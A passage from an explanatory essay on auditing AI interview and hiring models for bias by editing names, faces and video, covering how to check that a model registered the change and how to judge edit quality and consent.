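An auditor who finds low uptake will want to add cues. Kaufman and colleagues found that this worked well with human readers, and in their audit Keita and colleagues got near-perfect readings of minority applicants by combining a name with memberships and, for some groups, a language. But each added cue also gives the model other information. Fluency in Spanish suggests that an applicant is Hispanic, but it is also a useful skill for a teacher. Membership of a society for Black engineers suggests an active interest in engineering as well as race.

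Suppose that the invented interview model also reads résumés, and that perceiving an applicant as Black lowers the score by 2 points. A name alone has an uptake of 60 percent, so the average effect of the edit is

0.60 × (−2) = −1.2 points,

and dividing by uptake correctly gives −2. The auditor now adds a line to the Black version about mentoring young members of a Black engineering society. Uptake rises to 95 percent, but the model gives every résumé an extra point for mentoring. The average effect becomes

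0.95 × (−2) + 1 = −0.9 points,

and dividing by 0.95 gives about −0.95. The edit now signals race far more reliably, and the estimate is less than half the true effect.

Adding a similar line about mentoring to the White version would solve this if the model gives equal weight to both societies. Keita and colleagues gave their White versions details such as a university alumni network and local volunteer mentoring. The lines for different groups still described different activities, so the researchers say they cannot attribute differences between groups to race alone. The models also identified the White versions as White in only 8 percent of answers, and most of the other answers were that race could not be determined. Comparing the Black and White versions may therefore be closer to comparing a Black applicant with one of unknown race.

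For sex, they measured how much each part of the bundle contributed. Their men's and women's versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". For 300 résumés, they combined each set of names with each set of descriptions. The table shows how much the estimated salary rose with the male name, title and pronouns, with the male descriptions, and with both together, when the models were in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

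| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

All four models gave the man's version a higher salary, but for GPT-4o-mini the whole advantage came from the descriptions. The effect of the name, title and pronouns was too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who saw only the last column would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini estimated higher pay for a man than for an otherwise identical woman. The descriptions belong in the comparison if the auditor wants to know how the model treats men and women as people commonly describe them, but not if the target is the all-else-equal effect.

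An auditor can run the same test before choosing a bundle of cues. The auditor combines the old and new values of each cue in every possible way on a few hundred base items, then checks which cue changes the score. If the added cue changes it even when the name stays the same, the auditor should use matching wording in both versions or leave that cue out and accept lower uptake.

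## Editing faces, images and video frames

An edit to a face is harder to confine to one attribute than a change of name on a résumé. Image-editing software usually redraws the whole face, and often the whole picture, so even a good edit alters many pixels that have nothing to do with race, sex or age. The auditor has to choose a method whose side effects are unlikely to matter much to the decision being tested. In a video, the new face also has to match the person's speech, movement and voice, and any name on the screen.

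### Moving a face along a direction

Some image generators turn a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture of a face. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes how to alter those numbers to change an attribute of the face, such as its apparent age. Researchers fit a linear model that predicts apparent age from the vector, then make the face look older by moving the vector in the direction that raises the predicted age.

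To edit a real photograph, the auditor first looks for the vector that reproduces it most closely, a step known as inversion. The edited picture is then

x′ = G(z + λα),

where G is the generator, z is the photograph's vector, α is the direction and λ is the distance moved. Even with λ = 0, the result is a reconstruction of the photograph and may lose small details, such as an earring.

The direction also includes other features that tended to appear with the attribute in the generator's training pictures. According to *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022), making a person look older could also add glasses, and sex was often linked to smiling. *GANalyzer* (2023) found that anger, old age and being Black were all linked to looking male. An auditor who used such a direction to change an applicant's perceived race could therefore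 also make the applicant look more masculine.

A partial remedy is to subtract the overlap between two directions. If β is the direction for smiling, the auditor replaces α with

α′ = α − (α·β / β·β) β.

Because α′·β = 0, moving along α′ leaves the linear model's smile score unchanged. In *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (2020), making a face heavier also tended to open the mouth, and this kind of subtraction reduced the effect. But the auditor can subtract only traits that have an available direction, and a linear model may capture only part of a smile. The problem has continued since the early generators, and *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) still tries to separate facial muscle movements that often occur together.

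### Replacing the face

A second method puts another person's face on the speaker. Haut, Wohn and colleagues did this with DeepFaceLab in *Demographic Feature Isolation for Bias Research using Deepfakes* (2022). The program split both people's recordings into frames, found the face in each frame and paired faces whose features were in similar positions. It trained a neural network on these pairs, then used the network to redraw the speaker's face in every frame with the other person's features. The researchers then joined the frames and restored the original sound.

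Replacing the speaker's face leaves the clothes, body and background unchanged, but it changes more than race. The donor may be better looking or seem younger than the speaker. An auditor can reduce this problem by using several donors from each group, and by giving the White version a donor's face as well.

A swapped face may also fail to match the rest of the person. When Haut and colleagues put a White face on a Black speaker, the face no longer matched the neck and hair, and the researchers called the result "comically unconvincing". They used a dark-skinned South Asian speaker instead, but still needed many hours of manual work.

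### Giving an editor written instructions

Recent editors take instructions in ordinary language. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* used Google's Nano Banana Pro, with the same instruction for every photograph. The editor had to make the person look like a member of a given group by changing only the face, and to keep the expression, approximate age, clothes, pose, lighting and background. It was allowed to adjust the hair or accessories if the new face would otherwise look wrong.

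An editor may not follow such an instruction exactly, so the researchers measured how much the pictures differed inside and outside the face. The average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside. An auditor can undo any changes outside the face by copying the original pixels back there, although this may leave a visible edge at the neck.

Auditors need to check skin tone even when they want to change a different attribute. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that image editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71 percent of their outputs. They lightened it in 72 to 75 percent of Indian and Black portraits, compared with 44 percent of White ones. Apparent race changed in up to 14 percent of edits to Indian portraits and 1 percent of edits to White portraits. If an auditor asks for an older version of a Black applicant, the editor may also lighten the applicant's skin, and the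 estimated effect of age will then include an effect of skin tone.

| Method | What it usually preserves | What it tends to disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along a direction | Pose and general layout | Expression, glasses, apparent sex; fine detail in the face and background |
| Face replacement | Body, clothes, background, sound | Attractiveness, apparent age, lighting on the face; the joins at the neck and hair |
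| Written instruction | Most of the scene, if the editor complies | Skin tone, hair, expression, apparent age; small details elsewhere |

### Photographs of people in pain

Pain assessment is a hard test of face editing because the decision depends on the expression, which the edit must not change. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, started with 100 photographs of Black and White people in pain. They edited skin tone but not facial features, since new features might have changed how much pain the person seemed to be in. They also chose hairstyles that gave less indication of race. They made three edited versions of each photograph, one with a different skin tone, one with a different age and one with both changes, which brought the total to 400 pictures. They converted the pictures to greyscale to remove other differences between them.

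A deepfake detector classified none of the edited pictures as fake. A face-recognition program identified each pair as the same person, and another program detected no significant shift in the positions of facial landmarks.

The researchers recruited 2,000 assessors on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1,200 on Credamo, a similar platform where all the assessors were Chinese. The assessors rated muscle movements, which a standard formula combined into a pain score from 0 to 16:

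pain = brow lowering + the larger of (cheek raising, lid tightening) + the larger of (nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure.

| Assessors | Black | White | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 10.83 | 11.93 | 11.19 | 11.57 |
| Credamo | 9.56 | 10.60 | 9.83 | 10.34 |

On both platforms, the same faces received pain scores about one point lower when their skin was darker. Older versions of the faces scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than younger ones.

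Part of the gaps that Liu and colleagues attribute to bias could instead reflect how visible the expressions are. In a greyscale picture, a furrowed brow may be harder to see on darker skin. The White versions scored higher for brow lowering, lid tightening and nose wrinkling, all of which show partly as fine lines, while the Black versions scored higher for raising the upper lip. The landmark check could not rule out this explanation, because it records the brow's position but not how clearly its lines show. Similarly, an ageing edit adds wrinkles, which assessors might mistake for tense muscles.

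The researchers also trained a model on the ratings. Its predictions for the lighter and darker versions of a face differed by an average of 1.29 percent. Labeling both versions with the average of their two ratings during training reduced the difference by about a quarter, to 0.97 percent. Giving the model the person's race, age and sex as extra inputs made it more accurate but raised the difference to 13.4 percent.

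### Photographs of people at work

The face-only edits made with Nano Banana Pro began with 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations. Each photograph had ten versions, one for each combination of five racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. In one task, a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) was given two versions of the same photograph and asked to choose who appeared to earn more, who appeared better educated or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. There were 2,160 pairs for each question, and each model was given every pair in both orders. The researchers discarded 19.2 percent of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

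The table shows how often the preferred group won, averaged over all pairings of the ten groups. A model with no preference would score close to 50 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Better educated | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

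The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. On income, the versions showing Black women often lost to those showing almost every other group.

These figures measure how consistent the preferences were, but not how large. A model that estimated one person's income at $50,000 and the other's at $50,100 would choose the second person every time. The instructions also asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge appearances, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model could follow these instructions and still treat applicants equally, so the results are better evidence that the models know the stereotypes than that they would discriminate.

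In a third task, which was closer to a real decision, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on a job title, a short biography and a portrait. The task covered 24,000 combinations of biography and portrait. Changing only the face could change the salary, but the size and direction of the gaps depended on the model and the occupation. Some models recommended much lower salaries for non-White chief executives, while the gaps in other jobs were smaller or reversed.

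The researchers checked several side effects of the edits:

- GPT-4o identified the intended race and sex in 97.9 percent of the images it checked.
- The expression differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12.1 percent of versions. Dropping these versions left the pattern of safety judgements much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.
- When models chose a salary bracket from a single picture, the gap between men and women was 12.9 percent. It was 11.2 percent when the new face matched the sex of the original body, and 14.8 percent when it did not.
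- Flipping the picture from left to right changed the chosen salary bracket in about 18 percent of cases, although the gaps between groups did not change significantly.

If a harmless flip can change the answer as often as it did in the last check, a different answer after editing the apparent race in one applicant's picture is weak evidence that the model discriminated against that applicant.

### From one picture to a whole clip

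A three-minute interview at 25 frames a second contains 4,500 frames. If the software edits each one separately, the skin tone or hairline may flicker even though every frame looks convincing on its own. The new face must also remain convincing when the applicant turns sideways, passes a hand in front of it or leans into shadow, and its lips must close at the right moments in speech.

*Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (Spyrou, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2025) compared three video-editing methods on 67 clips of faces. FLATTEN tracks how parts of the picture move between frames, Tune-A-Video adapts an image generator to each clip, and TokenFlow edits selected frames and spreads the changes to the rest. A vision-language model judged whether each edit had worked. The researchers then had another model criticize the edited frames and rewrite the instructions.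 In the table, visual change is a standard measure of how different the edited frames look from the originals.

| Editor | Instructions | Age edit worked | Sex edit worked | Visual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLATTEN | Original | 60% | 75% | 0.161 |
| FLATTEN | Rewritten | 73% | 81% | 0.179 |
| Tune-A-Video | Original | 53% | 99% | 0.320 |
| Tune-A-Video | Rewritten | 82% | 99% | 0.370 |
| TokenFlow | Original | 67% | 84% | 0.227 |
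| TokenFlow | Rewritten | 94% | 91% | 0.253 |

Tune-A-Video almost always changed the apparent sex but also altered the picture most. Better instructions raised most of the success rates, and the visual change increased too. Some of that increase is the intended edit, since a face cannot look 30 years older without looking different, but an auditor who pushes for a stronger edit should also expect more unintended changes.

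The clips were also far easier to edit than an interview would be. Spyrou and colleagues used only the first 24 frames of each, about one second, so their results do not show whether an edit would last through three minutes of talking.

### Making the face, voice and words agree

Suppose the auditor changes an applicant's face from White to Black. The screen still shows the name Emily Walsh, her voice is the same, and in one answer she mentions growing up in a Norwegian family. The interview model receives all of this together, so the unchanged cues may outweigh the new face, or the model may respond to the contradiction between them.

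Editing only the face estimates how the score changes with the face when the voice, name and words stay the same. An employer would want to know this before deciding whether to remove the picture and score only the sound. Editing every channel estimates how the model scores someone whose whole presentation suggests another race. This is closer to what real applicants experience, but it changes more at once. Voice-conversion software may alter pitch, pace or clarity, and a new accent may suggest a different region or class.

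An auditor can make both comparisons by combining the old and new versions of each channel. The scores below are invented.

| | Original voice and name | New voice and name |
|---|---|---|
| Original face | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| New face | 60.5 | 59.5 |

Changing only the face lowers the score by 1.5 points, changing only the voice and name lowers it by 2, and changing everything lowers it by 2.5. The separate effects add up to 3.5 points, 1 point more than the joint effect.

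One explanation is that the model gives lower scores when the face suggests a different race from the voice and name. The scores in the table fit this exactly if the mismatch lowers the score of each mixed version by 0.5 points, changing the face lowers it by 1 point, and changing the voice and name lowers it by 1.5. Another explanation is that either change may be enough to alter the perceived race on many clips, so adding the other has little further effect. The auditor can check which race the model perceives in the mixed versions. If it already perceives most of them as Black, the second explanation becomes more likely.

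Some contradictions are easy to remove. The auditor can hide the on-screen name in both versions, or use one that suits either race, and check the captions and file name too. Changing the spoken words is harder because the lip movements must then match. This is another reason to leave out clips whose answers mention the attribute. In 2022, Haut and colleagues used the lip-sync software then available to try to make still pictures speak, but the results were obviously fake.

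### An early video experiment

Haut and colleagues tested whether a speaker's apparent race affects whether people believe them. In one comparison, people heard the same recording while looking at either a picture of a Black man or a version altered by software to make him look White. In another, they watched either a video of a South Asian speaker or a version of it with a White face. A third paired a still frame from each video with the same audio. The researchers collected 1,736 responses in total.

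| Comparison | Believed the original | Believed the whiter version |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Altered video | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| Still from the video | 71.5% | 68.4% |

The edits changed the race that people perceived, but none of the differences in belief was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of race. For the video, the results are consistent with anything from a fall in belief of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Each comparison also used only one speaker telling one true story.

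The edit may also have made the video look less authentic. Of the people asked, 291 of 328 agreed that the original was authentic, and 308 of 371 agreed that the deepfake was. Haut and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, but a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the deepfake made people suspicious, that could have hidden an advantage from looking White.

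### Edited job interviews

*Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) is the study closest to the audit of the interview model. It uses a public collection of 10,000 clips, each 15 seconds long, of people talking to a camera. Online workers had rated each speaker's personality and likelihood of getting an interview. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from the face, surroundings, sound and transcript, and another version that used only the picture.

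One study edited each video frame by moving its latent vector along a direction for sex, ethnicity or age. The voice and transcript were unchanged, so the study estimates the effect of the face. The baseline faces went through the same inversion into latent vectors, but with no attribute changed.

The researchers edited men to look like women, African-American people to look White or Asian, and people aged 40 or over to look younger. Men were the disadvantaged group in these data. The picture-only model gave them a mean interview score of 0.500 out of 1, compared with 0.526 for women. African-American speakers averaged 0.480 and White speakers 0.520. After the edit, the men's scores rose for interview, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. African-American speakers gained slightly in openness and extraversion. Older speakers also gained in these two traits but lost in conscientiousness.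 Mujtaba and Mahapatra show these changes in charts but do not give an average change per person.

The table shows the reported selection ratios before and after the edit, first when an employer takes the 200 highest scorers and then when it takes everyone who scores at least 0.75. Each ratio is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model would select, divided by the same share for the other group, so 1 means equal rates.

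| Edit | Top 200, picture only | Top 200, full model | Cut-off, picture only | Cut-off, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men to women | 0.29 → 3.31 | 0.44 → 1.80 | 0.18 → 4.58 | 0.20 → 2.09 |
| African-American to White or Asian | 0.29 → 1.08 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 1.31 → 3.19 | 0.22 → 0.77 |
| 40 or over to younger | 0.00 → 0.61 | 1.12 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 1.31 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

Mujtaba and Mahapatra emphasize the picture-only results, in which every ratio rose. The full model, which is more like a real interview scorer, gave much less uniform results. The edit for ethnicity barely changed who reached the top 200, and making older people look younger reduced their share. Only the edit for sex had a large effect in all four columns.

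Even that result is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the two selection rules because they showed the strongest bias in the original ratings. Strict rules also exaggerate small changes in score, since the top 200 are only about 3 percent of the 6,680 clips suitable for editing. Only 226 of those clips showed people aged 40 or over, so the ratios for age depend on very few people.

After changing the attribute, the researchers moved each face along another direction that improves image quality. They do not describe doing this for the baseline, so some edited faces may have scored higher because they looked cleaner. The ethnicity edit was also weak. A separate classifier still recognized 68 percent of the edited African-American speakers as African-American, compared with 92 percent before the edit.

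### Headscarves, wheelchairs and pregnancy

Some attributes are visible because of an object or a physical condition. A model is unlikely to miss a wheelchair, so whether it perceives the attribute is less of a concern, but the edit also adds information beyond that attribute. A headscarf, for example, suggests religion and perhaps how observant the wearer is. It also hides the hair, ears and neck, which a model may use to judge age or detect the face.

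The auditor has to decide which of these inferences count as part of the effect, as in Leavitt's example of Muslims in France. To measure the effect of religion alone, the auditor could have the applicant state in both versions where she grew up and which languages she speaks. To measure how the model treats women who look like many Muslim applicants in France, the auditor can let the model's inferences about origin and language vary.

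A comparison object helps separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of adding anything new to the picture. The auditor could compare the headscarf with a woollen hat that covers the same area, and the wheelchair with an office chair that has a large, visible back. The hat has its own associations, such as informality, so a version with no head covering is also useful.

Filming a real object, such as a wheelchair, may be simpler than adding it with software. Liu and colleagues mention a 2023 hiring study by Bellemare and others that randomly assigned professional actors to a standard chair or a wheelchair. If the same actor records both versions, the performances will differ slightly, so each version needs several takes. Filming also avoids removing a woman's headscarf with software, which would have to generate her hair.

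Pregnancy often does not show in an interview filmed from the shoulders up. An applicant could mention it, but then the two interviews differ in wording as well as in the perceived attribute. The model may also infer that she will soon take leave. To control for this, the auditor could have both applicants give the same start date and say they will be available throughout the first year. This separates the model's response to pregnancy from its response to expected absence. But expected absence is a common reason for discriminating against pregnant women, so the audit should also keep the version in which neither applicant mentions availability.

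### Rejecting bad edits

The auditor should write down the reasons for rejecting an edit before seeing any scores. The following list suits a recorded interview.

| What to inspect | Reject the pair if |
|---|---|
| Expression and gaze | A smile, frown or glance at the camera has appeared or disappeared |
| Other attributes | An age edit has changed apparent race or sex, or added glasses |
| Skin and hair | The face does not match the neck, ears or hands, or the hairline looks false |
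| Light and surroundings | Brightness, shadows, clothes or objects have changed |
| Movement | The face flickers, or slips when the head turns or a hand passes in front |
| Speech | The lips do not fit the sounds, or the voice has become faster, slower or less clear |
| Names and words | The screen, captions or answers contradict the new attribute |
| File | Length, resolution, compression or volume differs between versions |

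Reviewers should watch whole clips as well as single frames, without knowing the scores. Some should see only one version and not know whether it is an edit, since people who know where to look will find faults that others would miss. But an edit that convinces people may still contain traces that a model can detect.

If one version of a pair fails, the auditor should remove both and report how many pairs failed in each group. Removing pairs can change whom the audit represents. Mujtaba and Mahapatra had to drop clips in which the speaker was not facing the camera, which removed 39 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women.

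### Using real people's faces

Someone who recorded a job interview has not agreed to appear as a member of another race, so an auditor should ask for specific permission, explain which attributes will change and who will see the results, and let people withdraw. In face replacement, the person whose face is used has to agree too. Paid actors are often a better choice than real applicants, who may feel unable to refuse a request from a possible employer. Computer-generated people avoid the consent problem but may look less like the applicants the model will assess.

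Haut and colleagues warn that changing someone's apparent race can reinforce stereotypes or demean people. For this reason, the instruction for the face-only edits prohibited exaggerated racial traits. People from the groups shown should also review the edits before the audit begins. A caricatured edit is also bad evidence, because the model may be responding to the exaggeration rather than to the change in apparent race.

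A convincing edited video of a real person can cause harm if it circulates outside the audit. The auditor should label every edited file, limit access and delete the files on an agreed date. Before uploading faces to a commercial editor or to the interview model's vendor, the auditor should find out whether the company keeps the files or trains on them. Publishing examples requires separate permission, and viewers should never be able to mistake the edited version for a real recording.

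## Checking that the model registered the change

Suppose an auditor changes the applicant's apparent race in 1,000 clips and the interview model's scores stay the same. The model may ignore race, or it may have perceived the same race in both versions of each clip, in which case the audit has not tested whether race affects the scores.

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this could help explain their null result, because they did not measure how well the models registered the names. Leavitt notes that many studies of people measure perceived race in a separate sample, if at all.

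The auditor therefore needs to measure uptake by checking how the model reads both versions of each clip. Each clip then fits one of four descriptions:

| Perceived race | Score | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Perceived race affected the score, or something else in the edit did |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model registered the change, but it made no visible difference to the score |
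| Stays the same | Changes | The model responded to the cue without perceiving another race, the check missed a change in perception, or the edit altered something else |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The clip shows nothing about the effect of perceived race |

### Human raters and separate classifiers

The simplest check is to ask people what they perceive. In *AgentFairBench*, ten volunteers rated 30 names, and both they and the models identified the intended race every time. But the volunteers associated Black-coded names with lower status in 56 percent of their ratings, while one model did so far less often and another far more often.

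Human raters can tell the auditor whether an edit is clear to people, but not how a particular model perceives it. A video model may process only a few frames at low resolution and miss a change that is obvious to a person. It may also detect something that people overlook.

A separate classifier, a program trained to label race or sex in pictures, can check every clip cheaply. Mujtaba and Mahapatra used one and found that their ethnicity edit was weak. But the classifier may rely on different features than the audited model does. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) notes that skin tone varies widely within racial groups and that no tone belongs to only one group. If the classifier relies on skin tone and the interview model relies on face shape, the classifier will detect edits that the interview model does not register. The classifier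 is most useful for finding failed edits before the auditor spends money on the other checks.

### Asking the audited model

A more direct check is to ask the audited model itself, in a fresh session and without requesting a rating, as Gaebler and colleagues did. They showed their models the edited application, which is better than showing only the name because the rest of the file can change how a model interprets the name.

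The wording of the question can affect the model's answer. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request was for. When the models chose from a list, they labeled 70 percent of the disguised bias tests as fairness tests, but they gave the same label to 74 percent of control requests that contained no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2 percent of the disguised tests as fairness tests. A question about race could produce false readings in the same way, so the auditor should allow "cannot tell" as an answer and ask the same question about versions with no racial cue.

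Models also have default answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 inferred that nearly every user was White when the prompt contained no cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". Counting correct answers would overstate how often the first two models register the change. If a model perceives all 1,000 White versions as White but only 300 of the 1,000 Black versions as Black, it is right about 65 percent of the versions, but uptake is only 30 percent.

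Some interview models return only a number and cannot answer questions. If the auditor has no other way to measure uptake, Leavitt suggests calculating the result for a range of possible values. For example, an average effect of −1 point would imply an effect of −1.25 points among the clips where the model registered the change if uptake were 80 percent, and −2.5 points if it were 40 percent.

### Reporting an attribute and using it

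A model that can report an applicant's race might not use it in the decision. The names in *AgentFairBench* signalled race unmistakably, but even where the researchers found a consistent effect on hiring scores, the highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a clearer case of a model registering an attribute that did not affect its responses. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used more features common in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Four models tended to give plainer responses to this style, and GPT-4's were also less formal. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect, even though the internal activity of a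 small Llama model encoded the gender of the name, in much the same place as the writing style.

A cue can also change a model's answers without changing the attribute the model perceives. Dialect shifted OLMo-2's average answers by 4 to 8 percent, even though the model never inferred from it that a user was Black.

A model can respond to skin tone without representing a racial category. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked vision-language models questions such as whether the person in a picture was polite, and found that the probability of a "yes" differed across ten skin-tone groups. A model could produce this pattern by responding only to the shade of the skin. Similarly, a hiring model could learn from past decisions that people called Emily tend to get interviews, without grouping Emily with other names common among White people.

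An edit to skin tone can change the score without changing the model's answer about race. The auditor should not dismiss these clips as failed edits or divide their effect by an uptake figure that does not apply to them. If nothing else in the picture changed, the auditor has found an effect of skin tone and should report it as one.

What a model reports about a user's race often helps predict its decisions. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race they had signalled with the race the model inferred. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the inferred race predicted the advice, with a larger effect than the signalled race. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended asking for a salary $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White. This is a correlation, so some feature of the prompt could have influenced both the inference and the recommended salary.

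### Reading the attribute from internal activations

An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can look for the attribute there, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations. A probe can find information that doesn't show in the model's answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that answered "male" even though their middle layers carried a signal for "female". Removing one gender direction from a single middle layer of Qwen2-VL-7B reduced the share of "female" answers for pictures of nurses to 30 percent, so the signal did influence the model's answers.

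Without an intervention of this kind, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features important to both changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

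*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier researchers had already found a direction that changes the model's answer. So if a probe predicts the year but can't steer the model, the probe has failed to find a usable direction that the model does have.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used interventions to look for race in two small models that decided on university admissions and hiring. They searched for a part of the activations that they could copy from one applicant to another with the same result as changing the name. If H(t) and H(s) are the activations for applicants t and s, and P picks out the part that represents race, the intervention replaces H(t) with

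(1 − P) H(t) + P H(s).

Changing only the part of Gemma 2B's internal representation identified as race gave the same admissions decision as changing the name up to 85 percent of the time. Replacing that part with its average across all groups reduced the researchers' measure of unequal acceptance from 13.54 to 5.75, which is good evidence that the model had been using it. However, the researchers searched for anything that reproduced the effect of a new name, so the part they found may also represent class or other traits that the name conveys.

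It also worked poorly when Nguyen and Tan listed the applicant's details in bullet points instead of prose, or stated the race outright. An auditor should therefore look for the attribute in exactly the format the model scores. The auditor also needs to compare the result with the effect of removing a random part of the activations, because removing a random part made Gemma reject every applicant.

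### Model judges that seemed to ignore pictures

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows what a missed edit does to a similar test, though not one for discrimination. Developers use models as judges to score other models' reasoning about pictures, and the test checks whether the judges use the pictures at all.

In this test, a judge receives a chart and a piece of reasoning that wrongly claims, for example, that the tallest bar is blue. The researchers edit the chart so that the tallest bar really is blue, leave the text alone and see whether the judge changes its verdict. They also re-encode the original chart without changing its content, to measure how often verdicts change for no good reason. The grounding score is

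G = F − N,

where F is the share of verdicts that change after the edit and N is the share that change after re-encoding. A judge that ignores pictures scores 0, and one that always follows them scores 1.

Let R be the share of pictures on which the edit changes the judge's reading of the relevant feature. Then

F ≤ R, and therefore G ≤ R.

An edit can change the verdict only if it changes the judge's reading, meaning the value that the verdict uses. Otherwise the judge applies the same rule to the same text and the same reading, and reaches the same verdict. If the edit changes the reading in only 40 percent of pictures, it can change at most 40 percent of verdicts, even if the judge relies on the pictures completely. If the judge detects the blue bar but its prior expectations override it, that also counts as missing the edit.

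To check whether a low score comes from missed edits, Khanbayov and Kurban add a detection test on the unedited picture. The judge scores one piece of reasoning that describes the picture correctly and another that contains the false claim. The detection rate D is the share of cases in which the correct version scores higher. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the picture cannot exceed 50 percent on average.

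Now let a₁ be the share of original pictures that the judge reads correctly, and a₂ the share of edited pictures. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that D = a₁ and F = a₂ under certain assumptions, so

a₁ − a₂ = D − F = (D − G) − N.

They call this difference the edit-miss rate. For LLaVA-OneVision on charts, D was 0.65, G was 0.21 and N was 0.03, so the rate was 0.41. This is a net figure, because any pictures that became easier to read after the edit offset some of those that became harder.

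The identity requires a valid edit, one that really makes the false claim true, and three further assumptions:

- The verdict depends on the picture only through whether the judge's reading agrees with the claim in the text. Any randomness in the judge must also be the same for both pictures.
- The correct and false texts are equally plausible without the picture, and the judge applies the same scoring rule to both.
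- The judge never misreads the original picture as showing the exact value in the false claim.

The last assumption fails when a feature has only two possible values, because every misreading then produces the false one. This would be a problem for an audit that codes sex as male or female.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four collections of between 16 and 104 items. The table shows each judge's average across the collections.

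| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

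The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and collection. On the two larger collections, the typical judge followed only about 54 percent of the edits to features it could otherwise read. One of those collections uses two-valued features, so the identity does not strictly apply to half of the results behind that figure. Before testing a tenth judge, the researchers predicted that its detection rate would also be at least as high as its grounding score, and this was true on all four collections.

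By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, an auditor who rejected every judge with a grounding score below 0.20 would make six mistakes, because the detection rate was above 50 percent in six of those cases. Some of the six are weak examples. Llama's detection rate on charts was 51 percent, and two other cases had rates of 56 and 58 percent in a collection where judges working from the text alone reached up to 60 percent.

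The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 maps of the United States, each with one state highlighted. It detected the false claim every time on the original maps, but its grounding score was zero because none of its verdicts changed when the researchers highlighted a different state. According to the identity, it missed every edit. But its average underlying score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, although the scores rarely crossed the threshold between the two verdicts. At least some of the apparent failure to notice the edits therefore came from converting scores into verdicts. The auditor of the interview model should likewise analyse the scores from 0 to 100, even if the employer only cares who gets an invitation.

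### What carries over to a discrimination audit

If perception sufficiency holds, the interview model's score can change only on clips where the edit alters what the model perceives about the applicant, so the bound carries over. However, while a missed edit makes a judge look worse than it is, it makes a discriminating model look fair.

A good judge ought to change its verdict when the picture changes, so an unchanged verdict suggests that it missed the edit. This inference doesn't carry over to interview scores, because a fair interview model ought to give the same score whether or not it perceived the change.

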